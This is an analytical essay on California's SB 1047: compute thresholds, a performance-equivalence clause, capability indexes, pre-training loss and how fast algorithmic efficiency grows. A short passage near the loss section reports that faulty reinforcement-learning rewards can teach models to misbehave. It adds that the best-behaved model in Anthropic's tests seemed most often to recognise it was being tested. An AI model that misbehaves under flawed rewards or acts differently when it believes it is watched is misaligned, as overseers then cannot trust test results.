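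In the final text, the California Legislature moved the power to the existing Government Operations Agency. The agency would have to issue new regulations by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have to approve them. If the agency missed the first deadline, the 10^26 threshold would remain in force until it acted. The agency would also have to update a second threshold, for fine-tuned versions of covered models. Until 2027, a fine-tuned version would count as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

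This power could have partly replaced the deleted clause. The agency's figures had to reflect "technological developments" and the scientific literature, so it could have lowered the threshold as developers learned to do more with less compute. The change would have been public and applied to all developers, and none would have had to forecast its benchmark scores. However, the agency could set only compute thresholds. It could not have added a performance test or singled out a model that was unusually capable for its size. To cover one efficient model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, it would have had to cover every other model that used at least as much compute and met the bill's cost threshold.

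The cost floor also limited the effect of lowering the compute threshold. If $100 million bought 5 × 10^25 operations, a threshold of 10^25 would have covered no more models than a threshold of 5 × 10^25, because models trained with less compute would have cost too little. As computation became cheaper, the amount of compute needed to reach the cost floor would have risen, and the agency had no power to lower the floor in response.

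The evidence the agency had to consider was also weighted towards larger models. The final text told it to take into account the compute used to train "covered models" identified as reasonably likely to cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. A dangerous model below the threshold was not a covered model, so its compute was not part of this evidence. The agency also had to consider the views of researchers and other outsiders, who could have told it about such a model. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) records that the governor vetoed the bill on 29 September, so the agency never considered any of this evidence.

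## Comparing a real model with a hypothetical model trained at the threshold

Because no known model had been trained with 10^26 operations when Wiener introduced SB 1047, a developer would have had to estimate the reference score, R(10^26, 2024), for a hypothetical model. The developer could have predicted the score from scaling laws, extrapolated it from families of smaller models, calculated it on a capability index, or waited for someone to train a model above the threshold.

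### Predicting the loss

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, so a lower loss is better. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E, which they estimate at 1.69, is the loss that remains however large the model and its training data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size (A = 406.4, α = 0.34), and the third is the extra loss from its limited data (B = 410.7, β = 0.28).

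They also found that a developer with more compute should increase size and data in equal proportion, which in practice means about 20 tokens per parameter. Together with the usual approximation for training compute, this determines the size of the reference model:

10^26 = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

The reference model therefore has about 0.9 trillion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.035 + 0.079, or about 1.804. The same calculation for 10^25 operations gives 1.851, so ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only 0.047.

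The formula is not accurate enough to measure such a small difference. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the original data and found different constants. These give a loss of about 1.880 at 10^26 operations, and the two versions differ by more than the predicted gain from ten times as much compute. Extrapolating either version to the threshold also goes far beyond the original experiments. The largest of the 400 models had about 16 billion parameters, and the longest training runs used 500 billion tokens. Even a model that combined the two would have used about 5 × 10^22 operations, a two-thousandth of California's threshold. The constants also reflect the data and methods of 2022, two years before SB 1047's reference date.

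A typical developer might not have followed the rule of 20 tokens per parameter either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. Many developers train a smaller model on far more text because it costs less to run. By Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, a model with 0.29 trillion parameters trained on 58 trillion tokens would also use 10^26 operations and would reach almost the same loss, 1.799. But it could generate about three times as much text as a model that followed the rule, using the same computation, so it could do better on tests that limit the computation per task.

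### From loss to benchmark scores

Knowing the reference model's exact loss would not be enough to determine its benchmark scores. Loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, while a benchmark measures particular skills that may affect few of those tokens. Benchmark scores also have lower and upper limits. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, guessing earns 25%, and according to Understanding AI, errors in about 6.5% of the questions make it impossible to score much above 93% honestly. Between these limits, scores tend to rise slowly at first as compute increases, then quickly, then slowly again.

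A forecaster who has seen only the flat beginning of the curve can't tell where the steep part will start. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) found that forecasts over a tenfold increase in compute missed by an average of 6 percentage points for the overall score on a suite of hard tasks, and by 18 for individual tasks. An overall score is therefore a much more reliable basis for comparison with a hypothetical model than any single test. GPT-4 was within a factor of five of the 10^26 threshold, so a forecast from GPT-4 to the threshold would have needed a somewhat shorter extrapolation than Owen's.

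Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoid loss altogether. They use the published results of about 100 models from many families, a family being a series of models that one developer trained in much the same way at different sizes. They find that a few underlying abilities account for most differences in benchmark scores, and that within a family these abilities rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Simplified to one ability, the relationship is

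ability = u + v × log(training compute)

where u and v differ between families because some developers get more from each operation than others. An S-shaped curve then converts ability into a score on each benchmark.

The method works well for existing models. Ruan and colleagues could use GPT-4's results on simpler benchmarks to predict how well it would perform as an agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps. A hypothetical model has no benchmark results, so a forecaster has to start from its compute and choose a model family's values for u and v. Each family leads to a different prediction for 10^26 operations. SB 1047 did not specify which family to use, and the method can't determine this either.

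### Building a capability index

A capability index makes it possible to express the reference as a single number. Ho and colleagues built theirs from 1,324 scores that 179 models had obtained on 38 benchmarks. No model had taken every test, and they left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They assumed that each score depends on three quantities:

score = σ(s × (θ − d))

where θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and s determines how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

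A computer then searches for the values of θ, d and s that best fit all 1,324 scores. Models tested on different benchmarks can be compared because other models were tested on both. Many sets of values would fit equally well, just as the same temperatures can be written in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its s to 1.

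On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts that they would score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and an s of 4, they would score about 1.5% and 50%. A ten-point margin would therefore treat them as roughly equal on the easy test but not on the hard one. A margin in index points would give the same result whichever test was used.

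To estimate algorithmic efficiency, Ho and colleagues add training compute to the calculation:

θ = k × ln(C) + b

where C is the training compute, ln is the natural logarithm, k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share their data and algorithms and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. With k known, they could calculate b for every other model and see how quickly it rose among the leading ones. The increase was 0.297 a year. Dividing this by k and taking the exponential shows how much less compute a developer needs for the same capability, which comes to a factor of about six each year, though with wide uncertainty.

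Models with the same capability score can perform differently on particular tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming benchmark than its score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that uses images. The score also depends on the choice of benchmarks, in ways a legislator might not notice. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, although the questions stay the same.

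### A reference score for 2024

The second formula can be used to estimate the capability of a hypothetical model trained at the threshold, which SB 1047 left undefined. If a model's compute (C) and capability are roughly known, increasing its compute to 10^26 while keeping its methods (b) unchanged raises its capability by k × ln(10^26/C). The table shows this calculation for three OpenAI models, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and Ho and colleagues' scores and average k.

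| Starting model | Introduced | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability | Estimated capability at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.60 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.77 | 1.93 |
| o1 | September 2024 | about 4 × 10^25 | 2.28 | 2.43 |

The 2024 models GPT-4o and o1 are both reasonable examples of that year's methods, but the reference score is 1.93 using GPT-4o's methods and 2.43 using o1's. Of the 17 models whose capability scores Ho and colleagues list, seven fall between these two figures, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 itself. With no margin, these seven would match the reference based on GPT-4o but not the one based on o1.

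The uncertainty in k matters much less here. The three Llama families gave values from 0.12 to 0.20, and across that range the estimate based on GPT-4o moves only from 1.89 to 1.96. The extrapolation covers less than a factor of three in compute, so even a poor estimate of how much extra compute helps has little effect on the result. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the methods that the hypothetical developer is assumed to have used.

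The essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* makes a similar calculation for GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. It estimates in two ways how well the model should have performed given its pre-training compute. The first puts GPT-4.5's compute into a fitted curve. The second starts from GPT-4 and adds the improvement that the curve predicts for the extra compute, after allowing for two years of better methods. The results are very similar, but they are not independent checks because both rely on the same curve.

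### One amount of compute, many levels of performance

Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment shows how much performance can differ between two models trained with the same compute. They trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, and changed only the balance between size and data. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and about four times as much training text, and it scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher.

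Training after pre-training can separate models even further. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pre-training losses and scores on its internal capability index in December 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, gives the figures in the table's two middle columns, and the last column shows Ho and colleagues' scores. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is a common name for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024.

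| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's index | Ho and colleagues' index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 1.97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 2.22 |

Each company measures loss on its own private code, so OpenAI's losses can't be compared with Anthropic's. But within each company, models with almost identical losses differ by 10 to 22 points on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

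Two models with the same pre-training loss may have used different amounts of compute, because reinforcement learning adds operations that the pre-training loss does not reflect. But if Epoch AI is right that o1 needed less than 10% more compute than GPT-4o, that very small increase produced a gain of more than 15 points.

Anthropic is one of the competitors in this comparison, and its index is not public. According to hugobowne's notes on *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Still, Ho and colleagues' index ranks all seven models in the same order as Anthropic's. The two indexes share some data, so this agreement is weaker than independent confirmation, but it does make it unlikely that Anthropic's choice of tests produced the pattern.

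### Pre-training loss as the yardstick

If benchmark scores for a hypothetical model are too uncertain, a law could compare losses instead, covering any model that predicts text at least as well as the reference model. No legislator seems to have proposed this, but AI companies have argued about using loss as a shared measure for setting limits on how capable their models may become before safety research catches up.

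Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for measuring models by perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss. A loss of 0.99, which GPT-3.5 reached on OpenAI's test, corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, as though the model were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens at each step. Pachocki argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that developers' other techniques mostly put that intelligence to use. On this view, perplexity directly measures the source of a model's abilities.

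Perplexity also covers a wide range of abilities in one number, and it does not reach a ceiling as quickly as a benchmark does. OpenAI calculates it on internal code that it keeps out of training, so its models can't have memorised the answers. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) adds that letting a model reason at length does not lower its perplexity, so a law would not need to fix a token budget. The greatest advantage for a performance-equivalence clause may be timing, because a developer can forecast the loss before training and measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

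Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can be used to forecast a model's strength after pre-training. But it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important for a performance-equivalence clause is that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

OpenAI's own figures support this objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pre-training, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. The relationship between loss and capability has since changed again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining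 loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. 机器之心 reports that capability scores did not speed up as much. A law therefore could not assume that a given drop in loss always brings the same gain in capability.

Kaplan also objects that developers could make the loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. They could change how quickly the model learns at the end of pre-training, use a training objective other than predicting the next token, or leave the test data in an unfamiliar format. These changes need not make the finished product worse, and customers do not pay for a low loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives an extreme example. A model that could never write the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, even though it might be extremely capable.

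The remaining objection is that companies would respond to a rule restricting only pre-training by applying more reinforcement learning to smaller models. Kaplan expects this response and considers it more dangerous, because faulty reward schemes can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's automated tests, its more strongly pre-trained models misbehaved less. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and the best-behaved model also seemed most often to recognise that it was being tested.

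Loss still has some use despite these objections. Ivanov measured it for 19 publicly downloadable reasoning models on the same texts, correcting for differences in how they divide text into tokens. Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in the models' capability scores, and the type of text, such as code or web pages, made little difference. So regulators could compare losses across developers, at least when they can run the models themselves. But among models with the same loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on Epoch AI's index, about half the yearly gain of the best open models overall.

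Pachocki's proposal leaves room for this, since it would base the limits on loss and other measurements. A performance-equivalence clause leaves less room for it, because a test of pre-training loss would identify models trained on better data or with better pre-training algorithms but miss those whose ability comes from reinforcement learning.

### The weakest-reference problem

A law can avoid hypothetical models by comparing with real ones above the threshold, but it then has to specify which. SB 1047's April text did not. If any model above the threshold will do, the test becomes

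P(m) ≥ the lowest score of any model with C > T

and the worst model above the threshold sets the standard for everyone.

Gopher shows how far an inefficiently trained reference model can lower the effective threshold. Suppose a law had set its threshold just below the roughly 5 × 10^23 operations used to train Gopher, and Gopher were the reference model. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, Gopher's loss was about 1.99, which was high for that much compute because the model had too little training text for its size. A developer who followed the rule of 20 tokens per parameter could have reached the same loss with about 1.5 × 10^23 operations. The effective threshold would therefore fall by more than two-thirds, even if training methods had not improved since Chinchilla. Gopher was a competent model from a leading laboratory, and a worse reference model could lower the threshold much further.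 Someone could use 10^26 operations to train on faulty data and get a model that scores no better than guessing, which almost every other model could match.

A company might abandon a failed run, or train a very large model on video and have it score poorly on language benchmarks. Either model could lower the performance standard for everyone else unless the law excluded it. These cases are more plausible than deliberate manipulation, since a company is unlikely to spend more than $100 million on a bad model just to bring competitors under the law.

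Choosing the best model above the threshold causes the opposite problem. One exceptional model would raise the standard, and smaller models that matched all the others above the threshold would escape the rule. The median is more stable, but it requires several models, and for 2024 there were none. It can also move suddenly when there are few models. If three models score 90, 110 and 125, the median is 110, but adding a fourth that scores 90 would lower it to 100.

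Naming a specific model removes this instability, but makes the law depend on that model's strengths and weaknesses. GPT-4.5 would have been an obvious candidate in early 2025, if it did use more than 10^26 operations, which OpenAI has not confirmed. On Anthropic's index, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 and o3 all match GPT-4.5, while Claude 3.6 Sonnet falls four points short. A law that used a programming benchmark instead could have covered Claude 3.6 Sonnet as well. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

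Performance-equivalence clauses are meant to cover models like Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The professor Ethan Mollick, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reported that Anthropic had described the model as below 10^26 FLOP and as costing a few tens of millions of dollars to train. A compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would therefore have missed it. On Anthropic's index, a clause with GPT-4.5 as the reference would have covered it. On Ho and colleagues' index, a clause would have covered it if the hypothetical model used GPT-4o's methods, but not if it used o1's.

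The most workable solution is probably for a regulator to estimate the reference score once, publish it as a number on a particular capability index, and state the methods it assumed. Developers would then compare their models with that figure. The regulator would also have to fix the version of the index, because adding new models and benchmarks changes the scores of existing models. Epoch AI's public index limits this drift by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

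### Measuring the real model

Even with a published reference score, the comparison still requires the real model's own result, P(m). The choice of benchmark matters most when scores approach a ceiling. Understanding AI lists MMLU scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. If the reference score were 90% with a margin of five points, the clause would cover all three models, although GPT-4 used only about a fifth of the threshold compute.

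Prompts and tools can also change a score considerably. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Apollo Research, 2025) gives separate forecasts for models with basic prompts, tools and supporting software and for models where these are carefully optimised. A law has to apply the same conditions to the reference model as to the real one. Even Kaplan's comparison does not quite do this. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's models in their public versions.

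Test questions sometimes end up in a model's training data, and the model can score well by having memorized the answers. This contamination raises P(m) and could bring a weak model under the law. If it affected the models the regulator used to estimate the reference score, it would raise that score too and let other models fall outside the law. Private or newly written questions reduce both errors. Ivanov, for example, used only text that appeared after all the models' training data ended.

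Developers normally want high scores, but one whose model is close to the reference would want a low score. Kaplan thinks a general capability index is fairly resistant to this, because a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results, and auditors are more likely to discover a lie. That is true of the product as customers use it, but a developer that runs its own tests could more easily use poor prompts or a small token budget and report the low score accurately. The law would need to specify the test conditions or have someone else run the tests.

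Some uncertainty remains even when tests are run honestly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives o3 a score of 146.8 (range 143.9 to 148.9) and Grok 4 a score of 147.4 (range 144.6 to 150.0). If their errors are independent, the uncertainty in the difference is about 3.7 points either way, far more than the 0.7 points between them, so nobody could say with confidence which model is better.

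The uncertainty about a hypothetical reference model is larger still. The two estimates for 2024, based on GPT-4o and o1, differ by 0.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale, or about 12 points on Epoch AI's. A regulator can reduce measurement error by running more tests, but tests cannot show which methods a hypothetical developer would have used. Unless the law specifies those methods, the outcome for a model that falls between the two estimates may depend on who has the burden of proof. The law will probably cover the model if the developer must show that it does not match the reference, and probably will not if the regulator must show that it does.

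## How algorithmic progress widens the clause's coverage each year

A clause with a fixed reference date would cover more models every year, even if a regulator fixed the reference score and nobody disputed it. The clause's effective threshold is the training compute needed at a given date to match the reference model, and it would keep falling without any decision by legislators or officials.

### The effective threshold

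Let g be the gain in algorithmic efficiency over one year, so that a developer needs 1/g as much compute as a year earlier for the same performance. If the reference model needs T operations at the reference date t₀, a typical developer needs T/g a year later and T/g² after two years. In year t,

effective threshold = T / g^(t − t₀)

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

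The table applies the formula to SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations and its reference date of 2024. The costs cover only the final training run, at Denain and Wu's prices, held constant.

| Year | Effective threshold if g = 3 | Training cost | Effective threshold if g = 6 | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | $120–560 million | 10^26 | $120–560 million |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $13–62 million | 2.8 × 10^24 | $3.3–16 million |
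| 2028 | 1.2 × 10^24 | $1.5–6.9 million | 7.7 × 10^22 | $93,000–430,000 |

The effective threshold would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 25 months if g is 3, and after about 15 months if g is 6. By 2028, the clause would cover developers as small as a well-funded start-up if g is 3, and as small as a university department if g is 6.

It also mattered that SB 1047 named no day within 2024. Suppose a developer trains a model at the start of January 2026 and the yearly gain is sixfold. If the count starts on 1 January 2024, two years have passed and the effective threshold is 2.8 × 10^24 operations. If it starts on 31 December 2024, one year has passed and the threshold is 1.7 × 10^25. The law would therefore cover a developer using 10^25 operations only if the count started on 1 January.

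### Why the reference date causes the growth

The fixed date matters because better methods raise the score a developer gets from the same compute by roughly 0.3 a year on Ho and colleagues' index. The 2024 reference score, based on GPT-4o's methods, is 1.93. By 2026, a model trained with 10^26 operations would score about 2.52.

On the same figures, a developer with typical 2026 methods and 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, would produce a model that scores about 2.25. A clause dated 2024 covers this model because it beats the 2024 reference of 1.93, but a clause that uses a reference "in the year of release" does not, because the 2026 reference is 2.52. To be covered under the moving date, the developer would need methods five times as efficient as typical ones.

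Deleting the date would not have tied the clause to the current year, because "a model trained with 10^26 operations" could then mean a model from the current year or the oldest one on record, and a court would have to choose.

### The cost floor moves the other way

Better algorithms do not affect the $100 million cost floor that replaced the performance test, but cheaper compute does. If $100 million buys C₀ operations at the start and a dollar buys h times as much compute each year, then after t − t₀ years the floor exempts every model trained with less than

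C₀ × h^(t − t₀)

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts h at about 1.3. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that $100 million bought exactly 10^26 operations in 2024. The next table compares the two rules when g is 3. Its last column gives the compute a developer would have needed in 2024 to match the largest exempt model.

| Year | Smallest typical model that the clause covers | Largest model that the cost floor exempts | Compute needed to match that exempt model by 2024 methods |
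|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^28 |

By 2028, a developer could train a model that performs as well as one that would have taken 230 times the original compute threshold in 2024, and still have no obligations under the law. If algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold a year, the figure would be about 3,700 times. The floor also rises with inflation each year, which makes the exemption grow slightly faster.

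Zvi Mowshowitz noticed the reversal as soon as the amendment appeared, writing in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*: "Where the law previously strengthened over time, now it weakens further." He expected the cost of 10^26 operations to drop below $100 million before the end of 2024, based on Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's rough estimate of $70 million, or $110 million on older chips. His date was probably too early. If compute gets 1.3 times cheaper each year, the cost falls from Denain and Wu's 2026 range to below $100 million after about eight months at the low end and six and a half years at the high end.

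Mowshowitz also hoped the change would matter little in practice, because the biggest models would soon cost far more than $100 million. This assumes that the most expensive models are the ones to worry about. Yet some of the 2026 Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 training operations. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that Anthropic's figure includes post-training. A law that combined SB 1047's compute threshold with its cost floor would have missed these models.

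### How fast efficiency improves

Everything in the worked numbers depends on g, and researchers do not agree on it within a factor of ten.

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually start from a 2024 paper on language models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2024 paper analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that efficiency had grown 22,000-fold, or about 2.8 times a year, which is the source of the common "threefold" figure. The estimate covers only pre-training, and its statistical model assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. In fact, methods differ, and the leading developers also train the largest models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of methods from the effect of compute. One critic, Parker Whitfill, thinks correcting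 for this could cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

Ho and colleagues' newer estimate of a factor of 6 a year, from the capability index, depends heavily on k, the gain in capability from more compute. The estimate ranges from a factor of 4 to a factor of 20 depending on which of the three Llama families is used, though that choice hardly mattered for the reference score. If the calculation follows the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable ones, the average rises from 6 to 9.

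A performance-equivalence clause's coverage depends on how soon a smaller model can reach a level that a larger one has already reached, which is a more specific question than these papers address. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) measures this directly. For each of a series of capability levels, Scher finds the model that reached it with the least compute at each date and draws a line through those models. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. These figures count distillation and post-training as progress, as would a clause that tests the finished model.

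The trend lines are very noisy, though, with individual performance levels giving anything from 2-fold to 30,000-fold gains a year. Some lines start from an inefficient model. Grok-3 was the first in the data to reach one level, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with roughly a tenth of the compute, a gap too large to attribute to a week of algorithmic progress. Scher recalculated the trends with individual models left out and still found rapid gains at most levels. He also compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and performed better, which works out at roughly a 40-fold gain a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so greater compute use per task offsets part of the saving in training. After considering other evidence, Scher estimates a 20-fold gain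 a year.

Other estimates have less data behind them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds 1.6x a year when the size of the model and its training data stay fixed.

Anson Ho's 2026 article for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, reviews most of this evidence, including his own papers. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and estimates algorithmic progress at about tenfold a year. The table shows what each central estimate implies for a clause like SB 1047's.

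| Estimate | Method | Yearly gain | Range | Effective threshold in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments on small models, extrapolated | 2.1 | Sensitive to the extrapolation | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| The 2024 paper | Statistical model of pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability index and training compute | 6 | 1–50 | 7.7 × 10^22 |
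| Epoch AI's 2026 essay | Judgement from all the evidence | 10 | 2–50 | 10^22 |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each capability level | 20 | 2–200 | 6.3 × 10^20 |

The last figure is hard to believe. A single A100 chip at its peak speed performs 6.3 × 10^20 operations in a little over three weeks, and it seems unlikely that one chip will match a 10^26 model from 2024 so soon. Even a tenfold gain each year is implausible over longer periods. Epoch AI's essay points out that this rate would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, a broadly similar model from almost six years earlier. A high rate may well be accurate for the first two years after the reference date and still be a poor guide to the first four.

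Developers already face large uncertainty after two years. With Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 for g, the effective threshold in 2026 is between 2.5 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^22 operations. A company planning a run of 5 × 10^24 operations would be covered if g is 6 but not if g is 3, and SB 1047 did not specify which value to use.

The right rate also depends on how the April clause is read. Under the expected-performance reading, it should describe typical developers. Under the tested-performance reading, the first small models covered are the unusually efficient ones, so Scher's method is the better guide to when they appear, because it is designed to find them.

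### Gains that depend on scale

The formula assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small transformers (the design behind today's language models) and comparing them with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. They also removed later improvements one at a time to see how much compute each had saved. Most saved less than half, and together they made training less than ten times as efficient.

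By contrast, the efficiency gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers grew with compute. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better level that takes more compute to reach. Extended to the compute budgets of 2023, the same trend gives a gain in the hundreds. By this estimate, the move to transformers and the better balance between model size and training data found by Hoffmann and colleagues produced 88% of the progress that the researchers could explain (on a logarithmic scale). Both changes help mainly in large training runs. At 10^16 operations, a decade of progress may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold.

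This is a very long extrapolation, since the largest transformer had only 29 million parameters. The results also provide no evidence about reinforcement learning and little about better data, which may explain most of the recent gains, according to the Epoch AI essay. But if many improvements do work best at large scale, the effective threshold should fall more slowly over time, because each year's new methods have to save compute on runs the size of that year's threshold, and that size keeps shrinking.

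Suppose new methods cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 6 in a year at 10^26 operations, and this factor drops by one for every tenfold reduction in compute (the figures are invented). The yearly factors are then 6, 5.2, 4.5 and 3.9, and the effective threshold in 2028 is 1.8 × 10^23 operations. With a constant sixfold gain, it would be 7.7 × 10^22, less than half as high.

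*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses an invented example to show that a company's measured gain from better methods can depend on the size of the training run. The company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations in 2026 and calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, a gain of about 3.3. If it instead uses the 2026 methods in a run of 10^25 operations, the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a gain of 2.5. A regulator estimating the effective threshold would want the figure from the smaller run, because the clause concerns smaller models, but companies usually have more reason to measure the larger run.

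The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends as much on the baseline as on the scale. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. These models appear to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the yearly gain over that baseline is zero. A clause with a reference date uses the methods of that date, here 2024, as its baseline, so a rate measured from the methods of 2012 may be a poor guide to how fast the clause's coverage grows.

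### How many models and developers

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed various compute thresholds. They project the total compute available for training and divide it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 is 24 models above 10^26 operations and 77 above 10^25.

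With a threefold gain, the effective threshold in 2026 is close to 10^25, but the clause would not cover all 77 models. GPT-4, for example, used more compute than that, but with 2023 methods, so it would not match the reference. A fairer count includes only the models released each year above that year's effective threshold. The medians imply about 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026, and between 7 and 22 in 2025 above that year's effective threshold of 3.3 × 10^25. That makes roughly 40 to 55 models by the end of 2026, about twice as many as the compute threshold would cover without the clause.

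The count for 2028 is much less certain. In 2023, Epoch AI's database of notable models contained 4 above 10^25 operations, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23, so each tenfold reduction in the threshold multiplied the count by about three to five. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028. If the pattern of 2023 still held, a threefold gain would bring the number of newly covered models in that year to between 140 and 230, and a sixfold gain to between several hundred and a thousand. These are probably underestimates, because the database includes only models that are widely cited, widely used, expensive or otherwise notable, which excludes most small models.

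The clause would cover fewer developers than models, since one company often releases several models a year. But the models it adds are at the bottom of the range, where a developer is more likely to have only one.

Some of the growth would happen without any clause. Kumar and Manning expect 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 because developers keep using more compute. A threshold set relative to the largest model so far avoids both kinds of growth. They expect a law covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest model's training compute to take in about 15 new models every year.

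### Whether the widening is a fault

Supporters of a fixed reference date can argue that this widening is the purpose of the clause. A legislator who votes for it has judged that models at a certain level of ability need safeguards. If such a model could help someone build a biological weapon in 2024, an equally able one can do so in 2028, when many more people can afford to train it. The Epoch AI essay warns that soon after the leading models become good enough to help novices develop such weapons, the novices may be able to train equally good models themselves.

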